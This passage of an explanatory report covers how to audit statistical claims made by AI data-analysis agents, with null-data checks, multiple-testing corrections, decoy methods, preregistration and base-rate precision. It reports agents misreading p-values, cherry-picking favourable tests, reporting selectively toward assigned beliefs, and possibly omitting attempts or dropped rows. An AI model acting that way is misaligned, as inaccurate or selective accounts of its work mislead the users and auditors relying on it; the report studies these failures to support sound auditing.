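The researchers acknowledge that the threshold of 0.2 is a choice. Any value between 0.11 and 0.28 would have classified these eleven datasets the same way. A threshold of 0.3 would have included caschools, and one of 0.1 would have excluded mortgage. An evaluator could choose the threshold less arbitrarily by running the agent on signal datasets with the weakest effect worth detecting, then measuring how much their scores overlap with the scores for noise.

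Rewolinski and colleagues tried something similar by replacing the shuffled tables with tables in which the predictors explained 1% of the variance in the outcome. This comparison suits a user who needs an effect of at least a certain size, such as a school deciding whether smaller classes are worth the cost. The soccer and mortgage datasets no longer passed, because the agent's average score was already above 50 when the predictors explained only 1% of the variance.

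The number of runs matters most for the borderline cases. For eight of the datasets, five to ten runs usually gave the same classification as all 100, and soccer needed about 15. For caschools, samples of fewer than about 50 runs matched the full set's classification less than half the time. The classification for mortgage did not stabilize until about 100 runs, and even that may be too few, because if its true average is 53.5, a new set of 100 runs would pass the Yes check only about two times in three.

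### Why the agent claimed patterns in shuffled data

Rewolinski and colleagues attribute the vast majority of yes answers on shuffled data to two mistakes, one of which is misreading p-values. On a shuffled copy of the affairs data, the agent found that 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of people with children had had an affair. Its two tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87. The agent described these results as evidence that having children is associated with fewer affairs, and gave a score of 80.

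The other mistake is to run several tests and rely on the most favourable result. On a shuffled copy of the chimpanzee data, one model gave a p-value of 0.012 for sex, but age and help had no significant effect, and a simpler model showed no significant effects. The agent answered with a weak yes (60). The wording of the question makes this mistake more likely, because it covers age, sex and help together without stating whether an effect of one of them is enough.

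Asking an agent how stable a conclusion is doesn't replace the repeated runs. Rewolinski and colleagues gave each finished analysis to a second agent, which could read the code but not run anything. It had to estimate how many of 100 slightly different analyses would give a higher score. The rank correlation between its estimates and the share of other runs that actually scored higher was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data (1 would mean a perfect match in order). The estimates were therefore almost useless on shuffled data, where users most need a warning. Most estimates fell between 30 and 70. The task is hard because the agent has to compare one run with others it can't see.

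Human analysts disagree too. For the soccer data, three data scientists used the same scale to score 29 reports by separate human teams that had analysed the question in an earlier study. About 76% of the human reports and 86% of the agent's runs counted as a yes, and the human scores were more evenly spread. So some of the agent's instability may come from questions that competent people also answer differently.

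### More runs do not add data

Both checks measure the agent's behaviour on one table, so they can't detect an unlucky sample. If two unrelated columns happen to be clearly correlated in these 100 days, a competent agent will keep answering yes on the real table and mostly no on the shuffled copies, so the table will easily pass both checks even though the pattern is noise.

The checks can still expose an agent that confirms any claim or gives different answers from run to run. In the researchers' simulations, all eleven tables with a pure-noise outcome failed both checks, but with so few tables, the true pass rate for noise could be as high as about 24%.

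Because column shuffling also removes the links among the predictors, a low overlap could partly reflect the agent's reaction to those links.

*Inference after coding agents* proposes a different use of repeated runs, which corrects the p-value that the agent reported. The method draws many smaller samples from the real data and runs the agent's original analysis on each. It then reruns the agent on some samples where that analysis looks at least as favourable as it did originally, and on some where it looks worse. The correction is:

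corrected p = reported p × λ

where λ is the probability that the agent chooses the same analysis when it looks that favourable, divided by the overall probability that it chooses it. If the data don't influence the choice, λ is 1 and the p-value stands.

If an agent chooses a particular analysis with probability 1 − p, where p is the analysis's p-value, then when there is no effect, the chosen analysis is significant at the 5% level 9.75% of the time instead of 5%. For this agent λ = 2 − p, and multiplying a reported p-value of 0.03 by λ gives about 0.059. In a test on real data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant as when it was not, although it had explicitly tried to restrain its search.

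These smaller samples all come from the same table and share its chance patterns, so the method corrects for the agent's selection but adds no new evidence. Its guarantees apply to large datasets with independent rows, or independent groups of rows, and don't cover time series such as the shop's daily records. The guarantees also require the agent to report accurately which analysis it ran.

### Auditing the analysis

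An auditor should also check the analysis, starting with whether the method fits the data. That includes finding out what each row represents, whether several rows come from the same person or from consecutive days, and whether a few extreme values could explain the result.

GPT-5.4 failed at this step in the tumour example from *Fisher-R1*, where it fitted a straight line despite the outliers. Its code ran correctly and its conclusion followed from its p-value, so checking only those two things would have missed the error. An unsuitable method can also hide a pattern. In one of the paper's simulated tasks, 200 web requests go to two groups of servers, and a few take a very long time. A rank-based test finds a difference between the groups (p = 0.018), while an ordinary comparison of averages does not (p = 0.071). A second method that handles the suspected problem is worth running. If the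 two methods disagree, the auditor needs to look at the data before accepting either result.

The next step is to confirm that the p-value came from code that ran, since a language model can write a plausible number without calculating it. The auditor can run the saved script in a clean session and compare the p-value in its output with the one in the report. The number of rows should also match, because an agent may have dropped some without saying so.

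Finally, the conclusion has to follow from the result. The affairs answer fails this check because p-values of 0.78 and 0.87 can't support a score of 80. The result also has to point in the claimed direction. On a shuffled copy of the tooth-loss data, the agent gave a score of 60 to the claim that humans lose more teeth than other primates, although its own figures showed a higher rate in chimpanzees (6.5%) than in humans (5.4%).

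### P-Bench

P-Bench, a benchmark that Miao and colleagues introduced alongside Fisher-R1, measures how well agents handle this kind of analysis. Its 425 tasks use real datasets and come from economics papers, biology papers and biostatistics teaching materials. An automated system extracted statistical claims from these sources and reran the original analyses. The researchers kept only the claims that the system could reproduce, and took the correct p-values from the logs of those runs rather than from the papers. Experts then reviewed every task.

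Each task gives the agent a research question, a dataset and a description of the data, but not the method. The agent writes and runs code in R, a statistical programming language, then reports a p-value and whether it rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level. There are 203 easy tasks and 222 hard ones. A task is hard if the correct method needs careful setup, as survival analysis does, or if the researchers deliberately added a problem to the data, such as outliers.

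The Raw score is the share of tasks on which the agent makes the same decision as the reference analysis. The Strict score also requires a similar p-value. To compare p-values, the researchers convert each one to the point on a standard bell curve that would give it in a two-sided test:

z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the area under the curve to a z-value. The two z-values must be less than 0.5 apart. For example, if the reference p-value is 0.03, the agent's must lie between about 0.008 and 0.05. The table gives average percentages for single attempts.

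| Model | Easy, Raw | Easy, Strict | Hard, Raw | Hard, Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9 | 64.7 | 58.3 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 26.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.1 | 26.3 | 37.4 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 76.9 | 45.0 | 59.8 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8 | 46.1 | 58.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5 | 41.4 | 51.5 | 23.7 |
| Fisher-R1-14B (trained from the model above) | 87.4 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 33.0 |

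On the hard tasks, nearly half of GPT-5.4's correct decisions came with a p-value well away from the reference. Some of these decisions were probably lucky, since a yes-or-no decision is often right by chance. In other cases, the p-value may differ because the model used a different but reasonable method. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that several procedures can be defensible for one question, so a low Strict score does not reflect only mistakes.

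Fisher-R1-7B, a smaller model, failed the Strict standard on 213 of the 425 tasks when given one attempt at each. The researchers traced 78 of these failures to the choice or specification of the statistical model and 65 to mishandled data problems. They found no case in which Fisher-R1-7B set up the right analysis but got the p-value wrong. An auditor who only reran the code of an agent like this would confirm the p-value and miss most of the errors.

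P-Bench does not report false positives separately. In its Raw score, wrongly claimed effects, missed effects and answers that the grading program can't read all count as errors. Suppose that 100 of 200 tasks have a significant reference result. A model that claims an effect on 95 of those tasks and on 75 of the others scores 60%, with a false-positive rate of 75%. A model that claims an effect on 25 of the first group and 5 of the second also scores 60%, but its false-positive rate is 5%.

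Even a separate figure would not be a false-positive rate in the sense used for null datasets, because the answer key records the reference analysis's conclusion, which may be wrong. A claim that disagrees with the key departs from expert practice, but the pattern may still be real.

### Clean reports from selective searches

A report can pass all three parts of the audit and still be misleading. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave Claude Code agents opposing beliefs about four research questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Every agent received the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report.

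The agents' conclusions tended to match their assigned beliefs, yet an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%). In a sample of 40 reports, a majority of three human experts also found no such error in 31, although the experts often disagreed. The reviewers saw about as much detail as a published paper would give, so they didn't see the other 99 models.

Agents with opposing beliefs still reached different conclusions after the researchers shuffled the immigration data to remove any real effect. Their average estimates differed by 0.008, compared with 0.020 on the real data. An auditor therefore needs a log of every model the agent fitted, not just the one it reported.

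The researchers also propose an "m-value", the probability that another reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents with different beliefs produce many analyses. A low m-value means the reported result is unusual among those analyses. As *Inference after coding agents* points out, the m-value doesn't measure evidence against chance. It can also change when someone adds a more extreme belief to the set, even if the data and the reported analysis stay the same.

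## Correcting for the number of patterns searched

The number of models in an agent's log changes what its lowest p-value means. Suppose an agent tests nine columns of the shop's records against customer numbers, and none has a real connection with them. If the tests are independent and each uses the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. With 30 tests, the chance rises to 79%.

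The best result of a long search also tends to have a p-value clearly below 0.05, even when the data are pure noise. In 30 independent tests of noise, the smallest p-value is below 0.023 about half the time. So a p-value of 0.02 is unremarkable as the best of 30, although it would be fairly unusual for noise in a single planned test.

### What counts as an attempt, and how to log it

Attempts that the agent never mentions count too, because each of them was another chance to get a small p-value. Here is an invented log from the shop:

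| Attempt | Days included | Tested against customer numbers | p-value | In the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 100 | Temperature | 0.21 | No |
| 2 | Weekends | Temperature | 0.38 | No |
| 3 | All except five "unusual" days | Temperature | 0.09 | No |
| 4 | All 100 | Rainfall | 0.64 | No |
| 5 | Weekdays except the "unusual" days | Temperature | 0.03 | Yes |

A reader of the report sees one test with p = 0.03. Multiplying that by the five attempts gives 0.15, which is weak evidence. This overcorrects a little, because the tests share many of the same days, so they aren't independent. Rerunning the whole search on shuffled data accounts for the overlap but takes more computation.

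The program that runs the agent's code should write the log, since an agent asked afterwards to list its attempts may leave some out. For each test, the log should record the columns, the rows included, the method, the result and the time. It should also cover every session, because a user who runs the agent five times and keeps the most interesting report has searched about five times as much as the log of one session shows.

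An agent can search for patterns without producing p-values to count. It might plot every column, notice that one rises with customer numbers, and test only that one. The log would contain a single test, but the agent chose it after looking at all the columns. In that case, the claim needs a test on data the agent hasn't seen, or a rerun of the full search on shuffled copies of the data.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

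Liu told forecasting agents to allow for every model they had tried but didn't tell them how. Three standard corrections work directly on a list of p-values. Suppose an agent tests five patterns and gets p-values of 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.001, 0.03 and 0.4, and the user sets the limit at 10%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of tests, so each p-value must be at or below 0.10/5 = 0.02. This keeps the chance of any false claim at or below 10%, however the tests are related.

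Holm's correction gives the same guarantee and never accepts fewer claims. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and divides the limit by five for the first, four for the second and so on. It accepts claims in that order and stops at the first p-value above its divided limit.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) limits the false discovery rate instead. In any one search, some share of the accepted claims is false (zero if there are no claims), and the false discovery rate is the expected value of that share. BH sorts the p-values and compares the one in position r of L with

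limit = q × r / L

where q is the chosen false discovery rate. It finds the last p-value that meets its limit and accepts that claim and all those before it.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | BH limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.033 | 0.06 |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Claims accepted** | **3** | **4** | **4** |

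Holm and BH agree here, but BH becomes much more lenient in long lists with many real patterns. If 50 of 100 p-values are tiny, the 51st smallest needs to be at most 0.051 under BH and at most 0.002 under Holm.

The fourth claim passes BH partly because the three before it are strong. If the other four p-values had all been above 0.3, the limit for this claim would have been 0.02, and its p-value of 0.03 would have been too high. An agent could therefore get weak claims accepted by adding obvious patterns to the list, such as higher umbrella sales on wet days. If a user then deletes the obvious patterns and keeps the surprising one, the 10% guarantee no longer applies to what remains.

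### E-values and eBH

BH's guarantee holds if the tests are independent or related in certain ways. An agent's tests may be related in unknown ways, and the agent may choose each test after seeing earlier results. E-values are better suited to this kind of search.

An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the money a bettor has after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If there is no pattern, the bettor can't expect to profit, so a large e-value is evidence of a pattern.

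One formula for turning a p-value into an e-value is e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where the analyst chooses κ between 0 and 1 in advance. With κ = 0.5, this becomes e = 0.5 × p^(−0.5). The e-value version of BH, called eBH, sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and compares the one in position k of K with

limit = K / (k × q)

| p-value | e-value | eBH limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.0002 | 35.4 | 25 |
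| 0.001 | 15.8 | 16.7 |
| 0.03 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 10 |

The second e-value is the last to meet its limit, so eBH accepts two claims where BH accepted four. Much of the loss comes from converting the p-values to e-values. Under this formula, it takes a p-value of about 0.0006 to get an e-value of 20.

In return for losing two claims, eBH keeps the false discovery rate at or below 10% however the e-values are related. This guarantee alone would not justify the loss, because the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, a stricter form of BH, gives the same guarantee for a fixed list of p-values. It divides each BH limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.28, and would still accept four claims here.

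E-values help more when evidence arrives in stages. An agent can test a pattern on one batch of data, decide whether to test it on another, and multiply the e-values from successive batches. The product is still a valid e-value, whereas retesting until a p-value drops below 0.05 would not be valid.

Suppose the agent collects two more batches for the fourth pattern and gets p-values of 0.04 and 0.02. These convert to e-values of 2.5 and 3.5, and multiplying them in raises the pattern's e-value from 2.9 to about 25.5. The five e-values are now 50, 35.4, 25.5, 15.8 and 0.8. The fourth largest, 15.8, is above its limit of 12.5, so eBH accepts four claims.

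### Language models that search for patterns in other models

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested eBH on searches in which language-model agents looked for patterns in the behaviour of other models. One task was to find when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English for the same dish. Another was to find when an image generator draws cats of one colour disproportionately often.

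They started with five existing search methods. The simplest asks the target model about its own behaviour, while the most elaborate uses an "investigator agent" that adapts its queries and keeps a research log. In all five, the agent decides what to report by judgement, without a statistical test.

To estimate how many reported patterns were false, the researchers retested each pattern with 100 new queries. About half of the false patterns should get a p-value above 0.5, so the researchers doubled the share of p-values above 0.5 to estimate the false discovery rate. The estimates ranged from 0.4 to 0.95 across the five methods, and from 0.08 to 1.00 on individual tasks.

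The researchers then added eBH with a target false discovery rate of 10%. Each method used half its queries to find patterns and the other half to test them on new outputs. This lowered the false discovery rates to about the target, but with the same total number of queries, the methods found 36% fewer true patterns on average.

Part of that disadvantage comes from having to fix the number of patterns in advance. If an agent may test up to 50 patterns but tests only ten, eBH still uses 50 in its limits, which makes them five times as high as they would be with ten. Counting the tests afterwards instead would break the guarantee. If an agent stops after a lucky result, its list is shorter because of that luck, and the shorter list makes the result easier to accept.

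DISCO, Madras and colleagues' method, avoids this problem by limiting what the agent can learn as it searches. In its main form, the part of the system that chooses the next pattern receives only a rough band for each e-value, and never the target model's outputs. DISCO also stops testing a pattern once its e-value reaches a ceiling (50 in these experiments) or after a set number of rounds (three). These restrictions let the researchers bound the effect of luck on the number of tests and use the actual number in eBH after a small adjustment.

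The table gives averages for the text tasks and the image tasks. A true discovery is a pattern with p ≤ 0.05 in the retest.

| Method | False discovery rate, text | False discovery rate, images | True discoveries, text | True discoveries, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the target model | 0.93 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Asking the target model, with eBH | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Investigator agent | 0.27 | 0.53 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
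| Investigator agent, with eBH | 0.02 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Staged testing, eBH with a fixed number | 0.01 | 0.00 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 0.00 | 0.01 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Staged testing, no correction | 0.01 | 0.01 | 7.9 | 5.9 |

The fairest comparison for DISCO is staged testing with a fixed number, because both methods test patterns in rounds. DISCO found over 60% more true patterns than that method, though on one image task, about mirror symmetry, each found about one. DISCO's guarantee is slightly weaker than eBH's, since the researchers expect it to hold in about 97% of runs.

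The method in the last row accepts any pattern whose e-value reaches 10, without correcting for the number of patterns, yet only about 1% of its claims were false. So most of the improvement over the original methods probably came from testing each pattern on new outputs rather than from the correction. An e-value of 10 is already a demanding standard, and many of the patterns these agents chose to test were real. In a separate simulation where real patterns were rare, the uncorrected method exceeded its false discovery target, but DISCO did not.

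### Decoy patterns and a holdout set

Another way to correct for a search is to count how many fake patterns would pass it. *Measurement Under Selection* does this for an audit of the kinds of question that a language model gets wrong. Its procedure, called JANUS, starts with a list of yes-or-no properties of the questions, which the auditor fixes before looking at the errors. It then works as follows:

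1. Split the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. In the discovery set, calculate how much the model's error rate differs between questions with and without each property.
3. Make decoys by shuffling the yes-or-no labels of a property among the questions, and calculate the same difference for each decoy.
4. Find the smallest difference at which decoys suggest that no more than 10% of the selected properties are there by chance.
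5. Confirm a selected property only if the difference in the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

The estimate in the fourth step is

estimated false share = (L / K) × D / R

where L is the number of real properties, K is the number of decoys, and R and D are the numbers of each that pass. For example, suppose there are ten properties and 200 decoys, and six properties and ten decoys pass. About 5% of decoys pass, so chance alone would pass about 0.5 of the ten properties. Dividing by six gives an estimated false share of about 8%.

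In the main test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find codes in linked tables. JANUS confirmed six properties in 160 questions. Five involved long chains of lookups, where the error rate was 65% compared with 7.5% for short chains, so the six properties represent about two distinct findings. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) at a 10% false discovery rate, with the same holdout check, confirmed the same six. On samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, neither method confirmed any properties.

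To measure false reports, the researchers shuffled the model's errors among the questions 50,000 times, so that no property had a real connection to the errors. The table shows the share of these shuffled audits in which each method reported at least one pattern.

| Audit | BH, before holdout | BH, after holdout | JANUS, before holdout | JANUS, after holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables (10 properties, 200 decoys) | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
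| MuSiQue (7 properties, 100 decoys) | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 (41 properties, 100 decoys) | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

If every pattern is false, the false discovery rate equals the chance of reporting anything, so these figures are comparable with the 10% target. BH met that target every time. JANUS missed it badly on LongBench v2 before the holdout check, because 100 decoys are too few for 41 properties. If one property beats every decoy, D and the estimated false share are both zero, even though chance could easily produce that result. Adding 1 to D, much as the permutation formula adds 1 to its count, would raise the estimate for a lone property from 0 to 0.41, which is too high for JANUS to select it. With 1,000 decoys, the share of shuffled audits with a selected property fell to about 10% before the holdout check and 4% after it.

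The holdout check cuts false reports by about two-thirds or more in every row, but splitting such small samples leaves little power. In simulations with one real pattern, JANUS confirmed it this often:

| Difference in error rate | Linked tables | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 10 points | 3.3% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| 15 points | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% |

To confirm the pattern about 80% of the time, JANUS needed a difference of 36 to 37 points in the first two settings and 46 to 47 points in the third. The lack of findings on the two benchmarks therefore doesn't rule out error patterns that many auditors would want to know about.

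A secondary analysis of LongBench v2 illustrates why the correction and the holdout are both useful. The analysis tested 34 properties of the questions. In the discovery set, questions with the property that gave the strongest result had an error rate 36 points lower than other questions (p = 0.008). That p-value would look convincing alone, but the BH correction for 34 tests raises it to 0.28. In the holdout set, the difference was only 5 points.

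Decoys had no advantage over BH in these audits, where exact p-values were available. They may be more useful for a search that doesn't produce valid p-values, as long as there are many decoys.

### Choosing a model and prompt is also a search

A search can begin before anyone runs a statistical test. Suppose the shopkeeper asks a language model to label each customer's comment as a complaint or not, then tests whether complaints are more common on hot days. The result depends on the model and on how the prompt defines a complaint. Someone who tries several models or prompts and keeps the one that gives a significant result has searched, even if the final analysis includes only one test.

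In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of model and prompt affects whether a study reaches the right conclusion. They ran 37 labelling tasks from published social-science datasets with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They treated the result of the same test with human labels as correct.

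For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt did show one. Using only the seven best models reduced this to 69.7%. Where the human labels showed a significant difference, at least one combination found no significant difference in 98.1% of cases, and at least one found a significant difference in the opposite direction in 68.3%.

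Those figures describe what a determined researcher could do, but a well-meaning researcher who picks one combination also faces a high risk of error. GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in about 26% of cases where the human labels did not, and missed about 32% of the differences that the human labels showed. Labels assigned at random gave false positives only 8% of the time. Correcting for the number of prompts tried can't fix this, because labelling errors that differ between the groups make even a single planned test unreliable. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that imperfect labels can inflate or deflate p-values even when the labelling looks accurate.

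Some of the disagreements in the study are less serious than they sound. The human result also comes from a test at the 5% level, and Baumann and colleagues found that the false-positive risk approached 70% when that result was already close to significance. The study also used older models than today's. But better labelling may not remove the problem. On one task, labels with a weighted F1 score of 93% (a measure of accuracy on which 100% is perfect) still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

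Human labels help more than careful prompting. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%, though such a small sample misses many real differences. Statistical methods that use a human-labelled sample to correct the model's errors reduced false positives to the intended level, but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Baumann and colleagues also recommend recording every combination of model and prompt, which would extend the agent's log to the labelling stage.

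### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Researchers often guard against selective analysis by preregistering, which means publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data. This works because they can't try out the analysis on data that don't exist yet. It works less well when a language model produces the data, since a researcher can test dozens of prompts first and then preregister the one that gives the desired result.

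*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes preregistering an analysis to run on a model that has not yet been released. The researcher develops the analysis on current models, then preregisters the exact prompts, settings, exclusion rules, statistical test and criteria for which future models qualify. Only the result from the first qualifying model released afterwards counts.

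The researchers tried this on two tasks with no real effect to find, using 20 models and 11 ways of setting up each task. In the first, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The researchers assumed that none were, because the reviews predate public chatbots, and counted a setup as a "hack" if the model labelled at least 3% of them as AI-written. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and said which day had fewer calories. The second day was no more likely than the first to have fewer, and a setup counted as a hack if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

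On the next model, 17 of 23 peer review hacks (74%) and 32 of 44 diary hacks (73%) failed. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI when given them one at a time, but 13% when given them in batches of ten. The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, labelled none as AI in those batches. The researchers also preregistered the experiment in March 2026, and six of the seven setups that had hacked the preceding model failed on the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20.

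The diary result is weaker evidence than it appears. A fair coin would reach 53 heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time, so many of the hacks may have been luck. Of all 184 usable results on that task, 24% reached the 53% threshold. After a hack, the next model reached it barely more often, 27% of the time. The protocol gave the researcher a fresh draw, as intended, but that draw still often produced a false effect. An ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level would have required 59%, which only two of the 184 results reached. The future model therefore has to be used alongside a proper significance test.

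Waiting for a new model didn't reduce the chance of detecting real effects. When the researchers resampled the diaries to create a true difference, the next model confirmed it about as often as a second run of the same model did. The median wait for the next qualifying release was about ten days for a researcher preregistering on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026.

Using a newer model without preregistering would not offer the same protection, since four of the six models released after the preregistration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 setups. A researcher who preregisters could still search through setups by registering many privately and publishing only the one that worked. Some registries make this harder by blocking near-duplicate plans or making every plan public after a set period.

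## Using base rates to judge how often a reported pattern is real

Correcting for the number of patterns searched limits how often a search reports noise, but a user who receives a claim wants to know how likely it is to be true. That depends partly on how often there was a real pattern to find.

Suppose people give the shop model 1,000 datasets, and 10% of them contain a signal. The model has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 30%, so it reports a pattern in 80 of the 100 datasets with a signal and 270 of the 900 without one. Only 80 of its 350 reports are correct, so its precision is 23%. Its precision was 73% on the evaluator's test set, where half the datasets had a signal.

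### The precision formula

If B is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, then:

precision = B × D / (B × D + (1 − B) × F)

A more cautious model with a false-positive rate of 5% and a detection rate of 60% would make 60 true claims and 45 false ones, a precision of 57%. It would miss 20 more real patterns than the first model but make 225 fewer false claims. When real patterns are rare, false positives affect precision much more than missed patterns do. Even if the first model detected every real pattern, its precision would rise only to 27%.

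Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, recommends a simpler version that uses odds:

odds that a claim is true = odds before the claim × D / F

A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. A claim from the first model multiplies those odds by 80/30, or about 2.7, and a claim from the cautious model multiplies them by 60/5, or 12. This multiplier, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly a claim supports the pattern being real.

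The best-known use of this calculation is in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005), which uses the same formula as above, with a test's power as D and its significance level as F. The idea is much older. Ioannidis credits Wacholder and co-workers, and *Assessing the Probability that a Finding Is Genuine* mentions an earlier use by Morton in genetics. The worked example with 1,000 datasets follows *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014), which applies the calculation to an ordinary test at the 5% level. With 80% power and a 10% base rate, 1,000 tests produce 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so 36% of the positive results are wrong.

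Ioannidis also added a term for bias, the share of otherwise negative analyses that researchers report as findings anyway. With a bias of 10%, a test at the 5% level has an effective false-positive rate of 14.5%, and the likelihood ratio of a positive result from a test with 80% power drops from 16 to 5.7. Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected in a reply that even this supposedly minimal bias greatly weakens the evidence from any study, so Ioannidis's model can't prove that most findings are false. An evaluator can avoid that dispute by measuring the false-positive rate on null datasets. The shop model's measured rate of 30% already includes any bias in its analyses.

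Their other objection, which is harder to avoid, is that the formula uses only the verdict, so it treats a claim based on p = 0.0001 the same as one based on p = 0.04. The 23% is an average over all the model's claims, and a claim with a very small p-value from a planned test deserves more trust than that.

### Benchmarks with too many real patterns

The table shows how the precision of the two models changes with the base rate.

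| Base rate | First model (D = 80%, F = 30%) | Cautious model (D = 60%, F = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 11% |
| 5% | 12% | 39% |
| 10% | 23% | 57% |
| 25% | 47% | 80% |
| 50% | 73% | 92% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

On a benchmark where 90% of the datasets contain a real effect, both models look excellent and nearly equal.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this problem with real data. Their detector looked for the effect of economic announcements on stock-market futures prices by accepting any time window with a large enough price move. They ran it on three sets of candidate windows and checked the results against official records of the announcements.

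| Candidate windows | Base rate | Accepted | Real | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve meeting dates | 100% | 126 | 126 | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month (jobs figures) | 82% | 122 | 111 | 91% |
| Business days 6–16 of the month (inflation figures) | 10.5% | 596 | 109 | 18% |

Someone who validated the detector on the first two sets would have expected a precision of about 95% on the third. The detector handled empty windows about as well in the third set as in the second, wrongly accepting 35% of them compared with 31%. The first set had no empty windows, so it couldn't be used to measure false positives. The second had only 36, which narrowed the false-positive rate only to between 18 and 47%.

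Detection rates depend on the strength of the signal. The detector found 90% of the Federal Reserve announcements but only about two-thirds of the others. Huang and colleagues therefore simplify a little when they say that detection rates, like false-positive rates but unlike precision, carry over from one setting to another.

Language models that check citations have the same problem. In *HALLMARK* (2026), Kim, Brendel and Reizinger tested how well these models recognise false references. They made most of the false references by altering details of real ones. False references made up 54% of their main test set, but they estimated that the realistic share in conference submissions is about 2%. The precision figures below follow from the detection and false-positive rates they measured.

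| Model | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision, 54% false | Precision, 5% false | Precision, 2% false | Precision, 1% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 92% | 33% | 16% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 87% | 24% | 11% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 61% | 6% | 3% | 1% |

The models rank in the same order at every base rate, because the order depends only on D/F. But the base rate determines whether a checker is practical. If 200 of 10,000 references were false, Gemini would flag 95 false references and 490 genuine ones. Opus would flag 181 false references, but someone would also have to check about 1,500 genuine ones.

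The false-positive rate needs remeasuring from time to time. Opus 4.7's rate on the same test rose from 7% in May 2026 to 15% in September, an increase Kim and colleagues attribute to changes in the hosted service. Rewording the prompt moved models' rates by 10 to 37 percentage points.

*LLM-AR* (2025), which describes a system for predicting which company founders will succeed, reports a base rate of success of 10% in the test data and 1.9% in the real world. The system's precision was 59.5% in the test. If its detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 20% in real use.

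Some benchmarks by design have no null items, which are items with no real pattern to find. *AstaBench* (2025) includes tasks from DiscoveryBench, which give an agent a dataset and ask for the most specific hypothesis that the data support. These tasks presuppose that there is a relationship to find, so a high score doesn't show how often the agent would report a pattern where none exists.

### Estimating an unknown base rate

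The base rate in real use is usually unknown, but the model's own claims contain some information about it. If the evaluator has measured D and F, then:

base rate = (share of questions with a claim − F) / (D − F)

In the example, the model made claims on 350 of 1,000 datasets, so the estimate is (0.35 − 0.30)/(0.80 − 0.30), or 10%. Rogan and Gladen published this method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' work.

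The estimate can be very uncertain. If D and F each come from 200 test tables, the 95% interval for the base rate runs from 0 to about 23%, so the precision could be anywhere from 0 to 44%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate. Measuring that rate on 2,000 null tables would narrow the base-rate interval to about 3 to 17%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) computes this kind of interval by recalculating the estimate 10,000 times, each time drawing new data and new values for both error rates.

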